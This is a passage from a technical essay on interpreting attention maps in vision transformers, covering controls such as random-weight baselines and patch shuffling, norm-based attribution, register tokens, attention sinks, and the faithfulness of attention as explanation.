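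The error map does not show that attention affects accuracy. The interior of a field is uniform and easy to classify, while pixels at its edge often contain a mixture of materials, so attention and accuracy would go together even if neither affected the other. A fairer test would compare pixels at the same distance from the nearest class boundary to see whether those with more attention are classified correctly more often. The obvious control for the claim about the rollout is the same map from a model without the rollout. Ahmad and colleagues trained such a model for their accuracy comparison, where it scored 83.9 per cent on one scene and the full version scored 91.7, but their attention figures cover only the full version.

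Even a map that passed all these tests and outlined objects far better than an untrained network's map would not show separation, because a network that mixes what and where can have the same map as one that doesn't. In the three-patch example, suppose we append to each token a third coordinate that changes with both the colour and the location of the object. If the query and key matrices give this coordinate zero weight, the attention map stays exactly the same, even though the tokens now contain a coordinate that mixes the two factors.

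If anything, an attention map that outlines a cat is evidence against separation. The bright squares move when the cat moves, and they may change when a dog replaces the cat. Under the definition based on interventions, a quantity that responds to both changes is mixed. A good outline does show that queries and keys group an object's patches together, which is useful to know for segmentation but is a different claim from separation.

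### Patterns across images and heads

Averaging attention maps over many images removes most of the object shapes, because objects appear in different places. d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the maps of layers 1 and 10 over 100 images for DeiT, a vision transformer trained without extra data. Before training, the averages had no visible structure. After training, most heads in layer 1 concentrated on the query patch and the patches around it, while heads in layer 10 attended across the image. d'Ascoli and colleagues infer that ordinary attention learns to be local in its lower layers.

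This figure is much better than an overlay, mainly because its panel from before training rules out the architecture and the plotting method as causes of the local pattern. The random-weights control therefore weakens the object-shaped map as evidence but strengthens the averaged one.

The remaining alternative is that a head's averaged map looks local because neighbouring patches in a photograph tend to look alike. A head that matched patches purely by content would put extra weight near the query on average, even if it made no use of position. Rearranging the patches would distinguish the two explanations, because nearby patches would no longer tend to look alike.

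The same paper also turns the pattern into a number. For each query patch, it adds up the distances to all other patches, weighted by attention, and averages over the $L$ queries:

$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert \delta_{ij} \rVert$$

Here $\lVert \delta_{ij} \rVert$ is the distance between patches $i$ and $j$, counted in patches. A query that puts 0.8 of its weight on itself and 0.2 on a patch five columns away scores 1, as does a query that puts all its weight on an adjacent patch. For comparison, even attention on a 14 by 14 grid would score about 7.3. Averaged over 1,024 images, the score fell in every layer of DeiT during the first few epochs of training, then stayed low in the lower layers and rose again in the upper ones. A curve like this is hard to cherry-pick, but the alternative explanation about similar neighbours also applies to it.

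D'Ascoli and colleagues compare maps from single heads in DeiT and their own model, ConViT. DeiT's maps look alike across heads and layers. ConViT's look more varied, and in layer 2 two of the printed heads follow content while two follow position. Each ConViT head in the first ten layers computes one map from content and another from relative position, then adds them in proportions set by a learned gate. The gate's value is printed on every panel, and readers could use it to classify the heads without seeing the maps. The designers built in the division into two maps, and training only sets the proportions.

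It's worth checking even this figure against an intervention. The authors forced the gates of a trained ConViT to use only content or only position, and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

| Layers changed | Position only | Content only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 53.1% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 46.8% |

The collapse to 1.3 per cent fits the maps, which suggest that late layers work by content. The last column fits less well. The paper describes this small version of ConViT as using position in only its first four layers, but accuracy fell from 53.1 to 46.8 per cent when the number of content-only layers rose from five to ten. If the paper counts those layers from the input, as its discussion implies, the later gates cannot be exactly zero, and a share of positional attention too small to notice in a figure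 accounted for about six percentage points of accuracy.

Other work does find specialised heads in an ordinary vision transformer. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) draws a scatter plot for each head instead of a heat map. Every token from several images contributes two points, its query and its key, and a query should lie close to the keys it attends to. With the raw vectors it often doesn't, because the queries form one cloud and the keys another. But adding a fixed vector $v$ to every key adds the same amount, $x \cdot v$, to all of query $x$'s scores, and the softmax cancels it. *AttentionViz* can therefore move the clouds together without changing any attention weight. After this step, the correlation between distance and score was about −0.87 for one vision model and −0.88 for another.

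They then fed the network synthetic images. On images with gradients of colour and brightness in every orientation, one head arranged grey patches by brightness and another arranged coloured patches by hue, regardless of position. A third head sorted striped patterns by frequency and angle. Four heads in layers 1 and 2 linked each patch to its neighbour on the left, right, top or bottom, and heads in layers 3 and 4 linked whole rows or columns. Because the images vary one property while the patch's location varies freely, this test is closer to a controlled experiment than any test using photographs.

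Part of this evidence would also appear in an untrained network. The patch embedding is linear, so if we ignore position, a plain grey patch of brightness $b$ enters the first layer as $b\,u + w$, where $u$ and $w$ are fixed vectors. The queries and keys of grey patches therefore lie along a line in order of brightness, whatever the weights. The normalisation step before attention bends the line but keeps the order, so a first-layer plot of queries and keys is nearly guaranteed to be sorted by brightness. But random weights would rarely make each patch attend most to patches of its own brightness. Yeh and colleagues report that pattern in the heat maps of individual images, so the heat maps are stronger evidence than the plot.

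The sample is also smaller than "many inputs" suggests, with ten images per head for one vision model and four for the other. The heads were found by browsing 144 plots in several projections. Methods such as t-SNE, which flatten many dimensions into two, can distort distances badly. One researcher interviewed for the paper asked how to know whether to trust the plots, and another suggested looking at untrained or corrupted transformers.

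One head appeared to make every patch attend only to itself, and a follow-up comparison of its learned query and key matrices found a correlation of 0.94. This check uses only the weights, so it doesn't depend on the choice of images or projection. The other heads are good candidates for specialisation, but the plots leave out the value vectors, so a head that selects patches by hue may still pass on their shape and location.

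### Pictures of single channels

Each block of DaViT applies spatial attention within windows of 7 by 7 patches, then channel attention within groups of 32 channels. Ding and colleagues present the two steps as local and global, which is a different distinction from where a feature is and what it is. They describe channels as different abstract views of the entire image and suggest that some may contain different parts of an object. By that description, a channel includes spatial layout.

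They interpret their first figure, which shows an output channel beside the seven input channels with the highest weights, as showing that channel attention selects globally important regions and suppresses the background. There are at least two other possible explanations. One is that channels may look like this even without channel attention. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) plots single channels of a standard vision transformer, which has no channel attention. In a photograph of a lizard on gravel, one layer-5 channel is strongly active on almost all the gravel and not on the lizard. Other channels, even in deep layers, roughly segment the image in the same way.

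Averaging channels can also make the background fade, even when nothing has selected or suppressed it. Suppose seven channels all respond to a bird, and each also has unrelated speckle in the background. Their mean keeps the bird at full strength but reduces the speckle by a factor of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6.

If random or low-weighted channels looked much like the top seven, the figure would only show what channels at that depth look like. A clear difference is plausible, because each channel score is a sum over positions and is high when a query channel and a key channel are active in the same places. That difference would be good evidence that the weights are selective. But it would also mean channel attention weights its inputs partly by their spatial layout, so it would be poor evidence that the channel path is free of spatial information.

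If anyone prints DaViT's channel weights at several depths, there is a further trap. The model divides the scores by $\sqrt{32}$, the square root of the group size, but each score is a sum over all positions, and the number of positions changes from stage to stage. Suppose the queries and keys were pure noise, with independent entries of mean zero and variance one. For a 224 by 224 image, the scores would then have these standard deviations:

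| Stage | Positions | Standard deviation of scores | Typical largest weight among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,136 | 9.9 | nearly all |
| 2 | 784 | 4.9 | most |
| 3 | 196 | 2.5 | about half |
| 4 | 49 | 1.2 | about a fifth |

Unit-variance noise alone would make the channel maps look sharply selective in early stages and more evenly spread in late ones. Trained features aren't unit-variance noise, so the real trend may differ, but an author who saw this pattern would need to rule out that the attention calculation itself produced it before concluding that the network learned it.

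DaViT's other figure shows activations rather than attention. It compares one random channel per stage with channels from DeiT and from Swin, a transformer that also uses local windows. Ding and colleagues report that Swin's activations do not center on the main object until the last stage, that DeiT's lose detail, and that DaViT's highlight the main content in stage 1 and refine it in later stages.

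The ranking could easily be due to chance. If half the channels in DaViT and half in Swin looked focused at some stage, picking one channel at random from each would make DaViT look better a quarter of the time. DaViT's first stage also has a 56 by 56 grid, while a DeiT with 16-pixel patches has a 14 by 14 grid throughout, so DaViT's first-stage map can show detail with 16 times as many squares. A fair comparison would sample perhaps 20 channels per model and stage, reduce them all to the same grid size, and measure how much of the activation falls on the object.

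The accuracy tables in the same paper are better evidence that channel attention helps. A version of the smallest model with only window attention reached 81.1 per cent on ImageNet, and adding channel attention in all four stages raised this to 82.8. Accuracy was 82.8 per cent with window attention first, 82.6 with channel attention first, and 82.6 with the two in parallel. Only the parallel arrangement counts as disentangled in the architectural sense, and it scored almost the same as the other two.

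Ghiasi and colleagues also use activation maximisation, which needs no photographs. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a chosen channel's total activation over all patches. Penalties on rough images and random shifts of position and colour keep the result from turning into noise. For channels in the feed-forward layers, the method produced recognisable images that progressed from edges and textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones. For queries, keys and values, it produced uninterpretable high-frequency patterns in both early and deep layers.

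The authors suggest that layer size explains the difference. The feed-forward layer expands each token from 768 to 3,072 numbers. They hypothesise, without measuring it, that the extra room lets the network store "relatively disentangled" representations, while the smaller space forces several concepts into each channel.

The choice of axes could also explain the failure on single key channels. Like the sum-and-difference swap in the first section, rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves its attention weights unchanged. The computation therefore has no preferred axes, and a single query or key channel need not mean anything even if the vectors as a whole separate features cleanly. Values can be rotated too, because the output matrix can undo the rotation. Failure on single key channels is therefore weak evidence of mixing. The feed-forward layer is tied to particular axes because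 it applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. One could test the two explanations by maximising random combinations of feed-forward channels. If these looked as recognisable as the single channels, the feed-forward axes would not be special.

A recognisable image shows what a channel responds to but not where, because the method adds up the channel's activation over every patch. The activation maps show that the gravel channel also records where the gravel is. Most of the network seems to keep both kinds of information in the same channels.

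In the last layer, by contrast, the activation patterns become fairly uniform across the image. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the classifier trained on the [CLS] token to individual patch tokens, it averaged 75.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.2 for [CLS] itself. The change from the middle layers is more likely to come from the last layer spreading global information to every token, much as average pooling would, than from the network moving spatial information out of the channels.

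### Maps beside a table of similarities

Another kind of figure shows the attention map beside a matrix computed directly from the data. One example is in *Gated Transformer Networks for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2021), which presents a model for classifying recordings made up of several series, such as the signals from a set of sensors. The model has two transformers, a step-wise tower whose tokens are time steps and a channel-wise tower whose tokens are whole series. Each cell in the channel-wise tower's first-layer attention map therefore relates two recorded signals, which is easier to interpret than a relation between two learned features.

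For one sample from a data set of spoken vowels, the authors plot the channel-wise map beside the dynamic time warping (DTW) distances between the series, and the step-wise map beside the Euclidean distances between time steps. DTW measures how far apart two series are after stretching or compressing time to align them as well as possible. The authors single out four cells in the channel-wise map. Three have high weights, for channels 6 and 11, 7 and 11, and 3 and 4, and the channels in each pair follow similar trends. The fourth, for channels 3 and 11, has a low weight, and these channels follow different, even opposite, trends.

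However, channels 3 and 11 are close by DTW. Liu and colleagues respond that a small DTW distance does not mean two series are similar, and that attention revealed a difference that DTW did not. They may well be right about DTW. Measured by absolute differences, the rising series (0, 0.1, 0.2) has a DTW distance of 0.4 from its mirror image (0.2, 0.1, 0) and 14.7 from (0, 5, 10), which has the same shape. But if agreement with DTW is taken as support for attention, and any disagreement is blamed on DTW, no result of the comparison could count against attention.

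A stronger analysis would choose the measure first, and correlation would suit a claim about trends. It would then compute the agreement over all pairs of series and all test samples, and repeat this with untrained weights. The paper calls its channel-wise finding preliminary and says that the effect of distance on the step-wise weights is "not that obvious".

Even a close match would not settle whether the towers separate the features, because a similarity matrix of the series doesn't show what the other tower contains. The paper's ablation is more informative. On a data set of spoken Arabic digits, the step-wise tower alone reached 98.6 per cent accuracy, the channel-wise tower alone 98.3, and the full model 98.8. Each tower evidently had almost all the information needed for the task, so their information about the class must overlap heavily. The towers differed more on other data, such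 as PEMS, where the step-wise tower scored 94.0 per cent and the channel-wise tower 87.9.

The full model also has a gate that weights the two towers for each sample. On a sign-language data set, the step-wise tower received an average weight of 0.78. One printed pair, 0.0443 and 0.5557, must contain an error because the two weights should sum to one (0.9557 would fit). The weights show only how much the model scales each tower's output, so both outputs could still contain the same information.

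### Controls that would decide

The easiest control is to run the same architecture, images and plotting code with random weights, using several random seeds. Small initial weights often make untrained attention maps nearly uniform, so it helps to print them both with a shared colour range and with separate ones. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the structure is a faint pattern that rescaling made visible.

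Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a graded randomisation test for saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel matters to the output. They replaced trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and checked whether the map changed. If it doesn't change, it can't show much about what the network learned.

Raw attention maps need a modified randomisation procedure. The map of layer 3 depends only on layers 1 to 3, so randomising layers 12 down to 4 cannot change it, and the lack of change is not evidence of robustness. Instead, one test should randomise the query and key weights of the layer in question, to show whether the pattern depends on what that layer learned. A separate test should randomise the layers below it, to show whether the pattern depends on the features the layer receives.

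Shuffling an image's patches helps show whether a head attends by position or by content. The experimenter cuts the image into patches, rearranges them, and then adds the position embeddings. If a head attends to the right-hand neighbour, its weight stays one square to the right and falls on whatever patch is there now. If it attends to similar colours, its weight follows the coloured patches to their new places. The experimenter then puts the squares of the attention map back in their original order and correlates it with the unshuffled map. The correlation is near one for a pure content head and much lower for a pure position head. The test works best in early layers, because deeper layers receive features from a scrambled scene unlike anything in training, and their maps may change for that reason alone.

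For a figure like DaViT's, the top seven channels should be compared with random sets of seven from the same group. There are more than three million such sets, but a thousand random draws are enough. If the top set overlaps more with the object than 950 of the random sets do, the weights probably select for the object in that image. An extra panel showing the lowest seven channels is useful because it lets readers see the contrast.

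A pattern that appears in four out of four images could have a true frequency as low as 47 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This lower limit rises to 74 per cent for ten out of ten images and 97 per cent for 100 out of 100. These limits hold only if the author drew the images at random and decided what counts as the pattern before looking.

Most published attention figures do not use a score fixed in advance. If each of a model's 144 heads independently had a 5 per cent chance of looking specialised by luck on a given set of images, the chance that at least one would do so would be $1 - 0.95^{144}$, or 99.9 per cent. Browsing can find a candidate head, but the test has to use new images and a score chosen beforehand, such as the shuffling correlation or the attention distance $D$. The report should then give that score for all 144 heads, including those that do not look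 specialised.

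## Checking what the attended tokens contribute

A head that passes every one of these controls has shown only where it puts its weight. What it adds to a token also depends on the value vectors. For a single head, leaving out normalisation and constant terms, token $i$ becomes

$$x_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = x_j W_v W_o$$

Here $W_o$ is the output matrix, which maps the head's result back to the width of the residual stream. Token $j$ contributes the vector $A_{ij} f(x_j)$, whose norm (length) is the weight $A_{ij}$ times the norm of $f(x_j)$. The attention map shows the weight but not the norm of $f(x_j)$.

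Suppose a query puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two patches whose transformed vectors have norms of 0.1 and 5. Their contributions have norms of 0.08 and 1.0. The first patch is four times as bright in the heat map but contributes less than a tenth as much as the second. If the query's old vector has a norm of 10, the two patches together can change it by at most 1.08, so most of the new vector comes from the old one.

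### Weights and norms in a language model

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed norm-based analysis, which measures $\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$ instead of $A_{ij}$. BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, often puts very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Norm-based analysis helped explain why changing those weights hardly altered BERT's predictions, as earlier researchers had found.

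On 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, the attention weight on a separator and the norm of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69. High weights tended to fall on short vectors, so the separator's contribution stayed small. A head's weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to add, and placing them on the separator has little effect on the output.

For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so the weights were not systematically wrong there. But the norm rose with a word's rarity (a rank correlation of 0.75) while the weight did not (0.06), so BERT reduces the contribution of common words through their value vectors, which an attention map doesn't show. In a German-to-English translation model, the weighted norms also matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights did. This is probably the best evidence for the measure, because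 the reference alignments used to score it did not come from attention.

Norms ignore direction, however. Contributions of (3, 0), (−3, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) have norms of about 3, 3 and 0.5, but they add up to (0, 1) because the two long ones mostly cancel. Projecting each contribution onto the total gives shares of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The share of 0 hides the effect of the first contribution, without which the total would be (−3, 1). Reporting both the norm and the projection takes little effort and shows when cancellation matters.

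The original norm analysis also leaves out the residual connection and the normalisation step. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues added both in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) and found that attention's mixing of tokens affects the intermediate vectors less than people had assumed.

### Patches that store information about the whole image

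A heat map can mislabel a token's contribution even when the contribution's size is correct, because a late-layer token no longer represents only the patch where the map draws it. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found an extreme form of this in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabeled images.

In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had an output norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens appeared as isolated bright spots in the attention maps, often on plain background. They first stood out around layer 15 of 40 and about a third of the way through training, and only in the three largest of the six model sizes tested. Their patches closely resembled neighbouring patches, so the model could overwrite these tokens without losing much.

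Darcet and colleagues then fitted simple linear models to single tokens, to see what each kind of token contained:

| Token | Predicts its own position | Error in reconstructing its pixels | Classifies ImageNet | Classifies aircraft types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7% | 18.38 | 65.8% | 17.1% |
| High-norm patch | 22.8% | 25.23 | 69.0% | 79.1% |
| [CLS] | – | – | 86.0% | 87.3% |

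The high-norm tokens had lost much of their local information but kept some, since 22.8 per cent accuracy is far above chance on a grid of hundreds of squares. One such token from a patch of sky could identify an aircraft nearly as well as [CLS]. On ImageNet, these tokens beat ordinary patches by only about three points, so the strength of the "global information" finding depends heavily on the task.

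The proposed remedy was to add a few register tokens, which start from the same learned values for every image and are discarded at the end. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared and the attention maps became clean. On one benchmark, a method that finds objects from the features without labels improved from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 for OpenCLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, a 2025 paper, gets a similar effect in a model that has already been trained by editing the neurons that create the high-norm tokens.

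Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues later repeated the experiments in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They confirmed several of the main findings but also found high-norm tokens in some small models. Bach and colleagues report the same for a small supervised model in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (2025), where registers removed only part of the problem. In DINOv2-Large, Baxevanakis and colleagues found a patch that dominated the attention map without having an unusual norm. Bright spots and high-norm tokens therefore need to be measured separately.

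A token can receive high attention because its norm is large. *Bifocal* (2026), which presents a method for discarding image tokens in vision-language models, found that the eight highest-norm patches of an image took 17 to 22 per cent of the [CLS] attention. Each received 14 to 19 times as much as an ordinary patch, regardless of its content. This is the norm of the token itself, not of $f(x_j)$. The layer normalises tokens before computing the values, so a token with a very large norm may still contribute very little.

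Removing the high-norm tokens does not restore each patch's information to its original position. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored every patch by the cosine similarity between its final vector and that of [CLS]. The top-scoring patch lay inside the object's bounding box for 42.7 per cent of images in a supervised vision transformer, 41.5 per cent when registers were added, and 68.4 per cent in a convolutional network.

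Shi and colleagues also masked patches in the input image. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy, but masking the lowest-scoring ones reduced it sharply. Many background patches evidently end up with vectors that resemble the summary of the image, although their pixels add little to it. Shi and colleagues attribute this to object information spreading into the background during training. Their score measures similarity between final vectors rather than attention, but the result is also evidence against reading a late token as a description of its patch.

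### A clean map and a different summary

An author who overlays the last layer's [CLS] row on a photograph relies on what Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call the patch integration assumption. Under this assumption, the model's summary of the image is a weighted average of patch features, and the map gives the weights. With registers, the last attention layer computes a longer sum:

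$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i \; + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

The overlay covers only the patches, so it can be accurate about them and still reveal very little about the summary if most of the summary comes from the registers.

Lappe and Giese examined four published DINOv2 models with registers, with 21, 86, 300 and 1,100 million parameters. On photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, they averaged the last layer's [CLS] attention over heads and added up the weights on each kind of token. The two smaller models attended mostly to patches, and the two larger ones put more weight on registers. The largest model put most of its weight on patches for some photographs and almost none on them for others.

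These shares are still only weights. The registers might have had short value vectors, or repeated what the patches already held. To find out, Lappe and Giese set the final layer's weights on one kind of token to zero and computed the output from the other kind alone. They left out the residual connection at this stage and compared each restricted output with the full one, using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ hold two sets of features, with one row per image and every column centred on zero, then

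$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\;\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the similarity of every pair of images. CKA is the cosine between two such matrices flattened into vectors, so it is near 1 when both sets of features place the same images close together.

In an invented example, four images show a dog indoors, a dog outdoors, a cat indoors and a cat outdoors. The patches contribute 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The registers contribute 3 for indoors and −3 for outdoors along a separate axis, and the full output contains both contributions. The CKA with the full output is 0.11 for the patch part and 0.99 for the register part, although the patch part identifies every animal. If the registers contributed 1 and −1 instead, both CKAs would be 0.71. A low CKA for the patches means that they have little influence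 on which images end up close together in the full output, but they may still contain useful information.

In the two smaller DINOv2 models, the output from patches alone matched the full output almost perfectly, so the patch integration assumption described them well. The match was weaker in larger models, and in the largest one the registers alone reproduced the full output better than the patches did. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet photographs.

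A classification test gave a similar result. Lappe and Giese fitted a classifier to the full output using one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested it on the restricted outputs for one new photograph per class. In the two larger models, the classifier did poorly on the output from patches alone, even when any of its top five guesses could count as correct. They conclude that the class information does not come from the patches at this point.

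That claim is slightly stronger than the test supports, because the classifier was fitted only to full outputs. In the example with dogs and cats, a classifier that relied on the indoor axis would fail on the patch part because that part lacks the axis, whatever else the patches contained. Fitting a second classifier to the patch-only outputs would show whether the information is missing or just arranged differently.

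The paper's most striking case is a single photograph, for which the largest model's attention map has bright artifacts without registers and is clean with them. In the model with registers, the cosine similarity between the patch part and the full output of the layer was −0.0092. Two random vectors of this model's width, 1,536 numbers, typically have a cosine similarity about 0.03 away from zero, so the patch part and the full output were essentially orthogonal.

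If the full output is the plain sum above, the cosine's sign is also informative. Two unrelated parts would give a small positive cosine, because the total includes the patch part. A value just below zero means that the registers slightly more than cancelled the patches along the patches' own direction. Lappe and Giese say that not every image shows a gap this large, so the number illustrates the problem but does not estimate its typical size. The CKA results are the better evidence that local and global features had become decoupled in the large models, which was not visible in the clean map.

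Anyone publishing such a map can check for this without training anything. The check measures the total attention weight on non-patch tokens, the norm of the patches' contribution relative to the other contributions, and the cosine between the patches' contribution and the full attention output. The report should give the mean and spread of each over a few hundred images.

### Do registers depend on the image?

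Registers may supply information about a photograph even if their cosine similarity between photographs is very high. In the largest model, the highest-norm register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but Lappe and Giese point out that a few very large coordinates dominate this figure, and that the layer scales them down before attention. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, which falls to 0.5 if we divide the first coordinate by 100.

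The same caution applies to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), which found that the high-norm tokens of another vision transformer, CLIP, had cosine similarities above 0.99 across 1,000 images. It concludes that these tokens are largely independent of the input. That may be true, but showing it would require repeating the measurement after normalisation.

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, offer more direct evidence. They trained a decoder to rebuild images from DINOv2's patches and registers together. When they kept the patches fixed and swapped in registers from a recoloured copy of the image, the average colour of the rebuilt image moved towards that of the copy. With registers from a different scene, the brightness changed in the expected direction in 19 of 20 trials and the sharpness in all 20. A decoder given registers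 alone recovered some colour and texture but lost most of the objects and layout.

So the registers carry information about the image, much of it about overall appearance. This agrees with *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which linked register-specific features to illumination and motion blur. The decoder result does not show that DINOv2's own [CLS] token uses this information, because the decoder learned separately to read the registers.

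### The [CLS] token as a register

The second half of Lappe and Giese's paper shows that a model can bypass its patches without any registers. The [CLS] token also starts from a learned vector, and the residual connection passes its old value straight into its new one:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + a_{\text{CLS}}\, v_{\text{CLS}} + o_{\text{CLS}}^{\text{prev}}$$

The last term has no attention weight, so it cannot appear in an attention map. Its influence depends on its size relative to the other terms, which can change during training.

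In the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers, Lappe and Giese compared the norm of the old [CLS] vector's contribution with that of the patch part. Both contributed in the three smaller models, while the old [CLS] vector dominated in the largest. They also compared the [CLS] token at each layer with its final value. In the three smaller models the similarity jumped at the last layer, as expected if the final patches determine that value. In the largest it rose gradually, and the last layer made only small corrections. CKA also showed that the patch part no longer reproduced the full output in the larger models.

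The summary still depends on the photograph. Registers and [CLS] start out the same for every image, so everything specific to an image in them came from patches in some earlier layer, and the last layer's map can't show that transfer. Attention rollout could trace some of it, but it weights the old vector and the update equally, which is a poor fit for a model whose last update to [CLS] is small.

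Lappe and Giese suspect that the large models have more capacity than their training task needs, and so finish the summary early. They recommend building future models without registers and without a [CLS] token in the hidden layers. However, all the models they tested belong to one family, and they did not measure how the change would affect accuracy. Results from Darcet and colleagues suggest that it could reduce accuracy, since registers improved segmentation in DINOv2, which depends on good patch features.

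### Attention sinks with and without content

Registers and high-norm patches are both attention sinks, tokens that draw heavy attention from many queries and appear as vertical stripes in the full map. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that two different computations can produce the same stripe. In one, the sink's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing when it attends there, as BERT does with the separator token. In the other, called broadcast, the sink's value vector has a normal size, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token.

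The value norm tells them apart. Suppose every query in a group puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight on the sink, no value has a norm above $V$, and the head's output never exceeds $\delta$. Then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink receives 95 per cent of the attention weight, the other tokens' value vectors have norms of up to 5, and the output has a norm below 0.1, then the norm of the sink's value vector can be at most about 0.37.

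They confirmed this in a small model trained to leave some of its tokens unchanged. Those tokens put 99.3 per cent of their attention on the sink, whose value had a norm of 0.063, compared with 7.9 for ordinary values. Setting the sink's value to zero did not change the error. Replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error from 0.019 to 0.50, which shows that the attention weights could pass information along and that the sink contributed almost nothing because its value was so small.

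The largest DINOv2 model has both empty sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, and broadcasting sinks, which occur deeper. When registers are added, most of the sinks' attention moves to them, but both behaviours continue. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, likewise describes registers as relocating sinks. In Fesser and colleagues' analysis, most register sinks had small values and only a minority broadcast. A large share of attention on registers therefore could not have shown Lappe and Giese whether the registers contributed. They had to restrict the final layer to show that they did.

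Sinks also complicate tests that delete tokens. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when the largest tokens are missing, others grow large in their place. Deleting a sink in an early layer may therefore have little effect, even if the model depends on having one. Restricting only the final layer avoids this problem because there is no later layer where a replacement could form.

Fesser and colleagues found that, in the heads they tested, broadcasting sinks contribute mostly the same content for all images. When they replaced such a sink's value with the value from another image, the final patch vectors changed much less than when they inserted an ordinary value. This is stronger evidence of image-independence than a high cosine, because it concerns the values that attention mixes. It doesn't contradict the decoder experiment by Drexlin and colleagues, which used complete register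 vectors at the end of the network.

*Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suggests that registers may also have different roles. In the image generators it studied, the highest-norm tokens acted as sinks, and linear classifiers performed worst on them. Tokens with moderate norms held varied information about the image, and different registers attended to different regions. Averaging all the registers into a single "global" part can hide these differences.

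### Local and global are not spatial and channel

Lappe and Giese's title refers to decoupling local and global features, which differs from separating spatial and channel information. Local and global describe how much of the image a token's vector reflects. In a network with registers, this is mainly a difference between rows of the feature matrix, with patches in some rows and [CLS] and registers in others. Spatial and channel refer to the two axes of that matrix, and every row, local or global, has an entry in every channel.

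The three patches from the first section have tokens (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A register that stores their average holds (0.67, 0.33), which is global and doesn't change when we shuffle the patches. A register that stores the first patch minus the third holds (1, −1). It is also global, because no single patch determines it, but swapping those two patches turns it into (−1, 1). A global vector can therefore contain information about layout, such as whether the dog is to the left of the cat. A network could keep its local and global features completely separate while both mixed information about what is in the image with information about where it is.

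The reverse is also possible. A purely local feature could separate what from where if the patch token kept colour in one set of channels and the object's location in another.

The two distinctions can overlap. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that the normalisation step before attention pushes [CLS] and patch vectors apart, even in models with registers. It can do this because some channels have large values only in patches and others only in [CLS], and this pattern strengthens in deeper layers. Giving the two kinds of token separate weights in some layers raised segmentation scores by up to 2.2 points on average.

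They describe this as disentangling the processing of the two token types, which is accurate in the architectural sense. Particular channels also distinguish local from global tokens. But a channel with large values only in patch tokens could be responding to fur, to the left edge of the image, or to fur at the left edge. Finding out which would require images with the fur in different positions.

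## Checking whether predictions depend on the attention weights

The checks in the previous section trace information from the patches into the [CLS] vector. The classifier may ignore much of that vector, so these checks do not show which patches the prediction depends on. A heat map's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the output depends on, while its plausibility is how right it looks to a person.

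A map can be faithful to the model without looking right to an expert, and vice versa. Suppose a model that detects breast lesions relies on a scanner artifact that happened to accompany cancer in the training data. A map that highlights the artifact is faithful, although a radiologist would have no use for it. If the map highlights the lesion instead, it looks right, but altering that region may hardly change the prediction, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*.

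Some definitions of faithfulness don't separate whether attention weights reflect what the model relies on from whether they match human judgement. Tutek and Šnajder (*Staying True to Your Word*, 2020) call attention weights faithful if they fall mostly on the words a human reader would judge relevant to the decision. Under that definition, an accurate map of a model that had learned to rely on the wrong words would count as unfaithful.

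### Different weights, same prediction

The argument over faithfulness started with recurrent language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then assigns the words weights $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the weighted average of the states into a prediction. With two classes,

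$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

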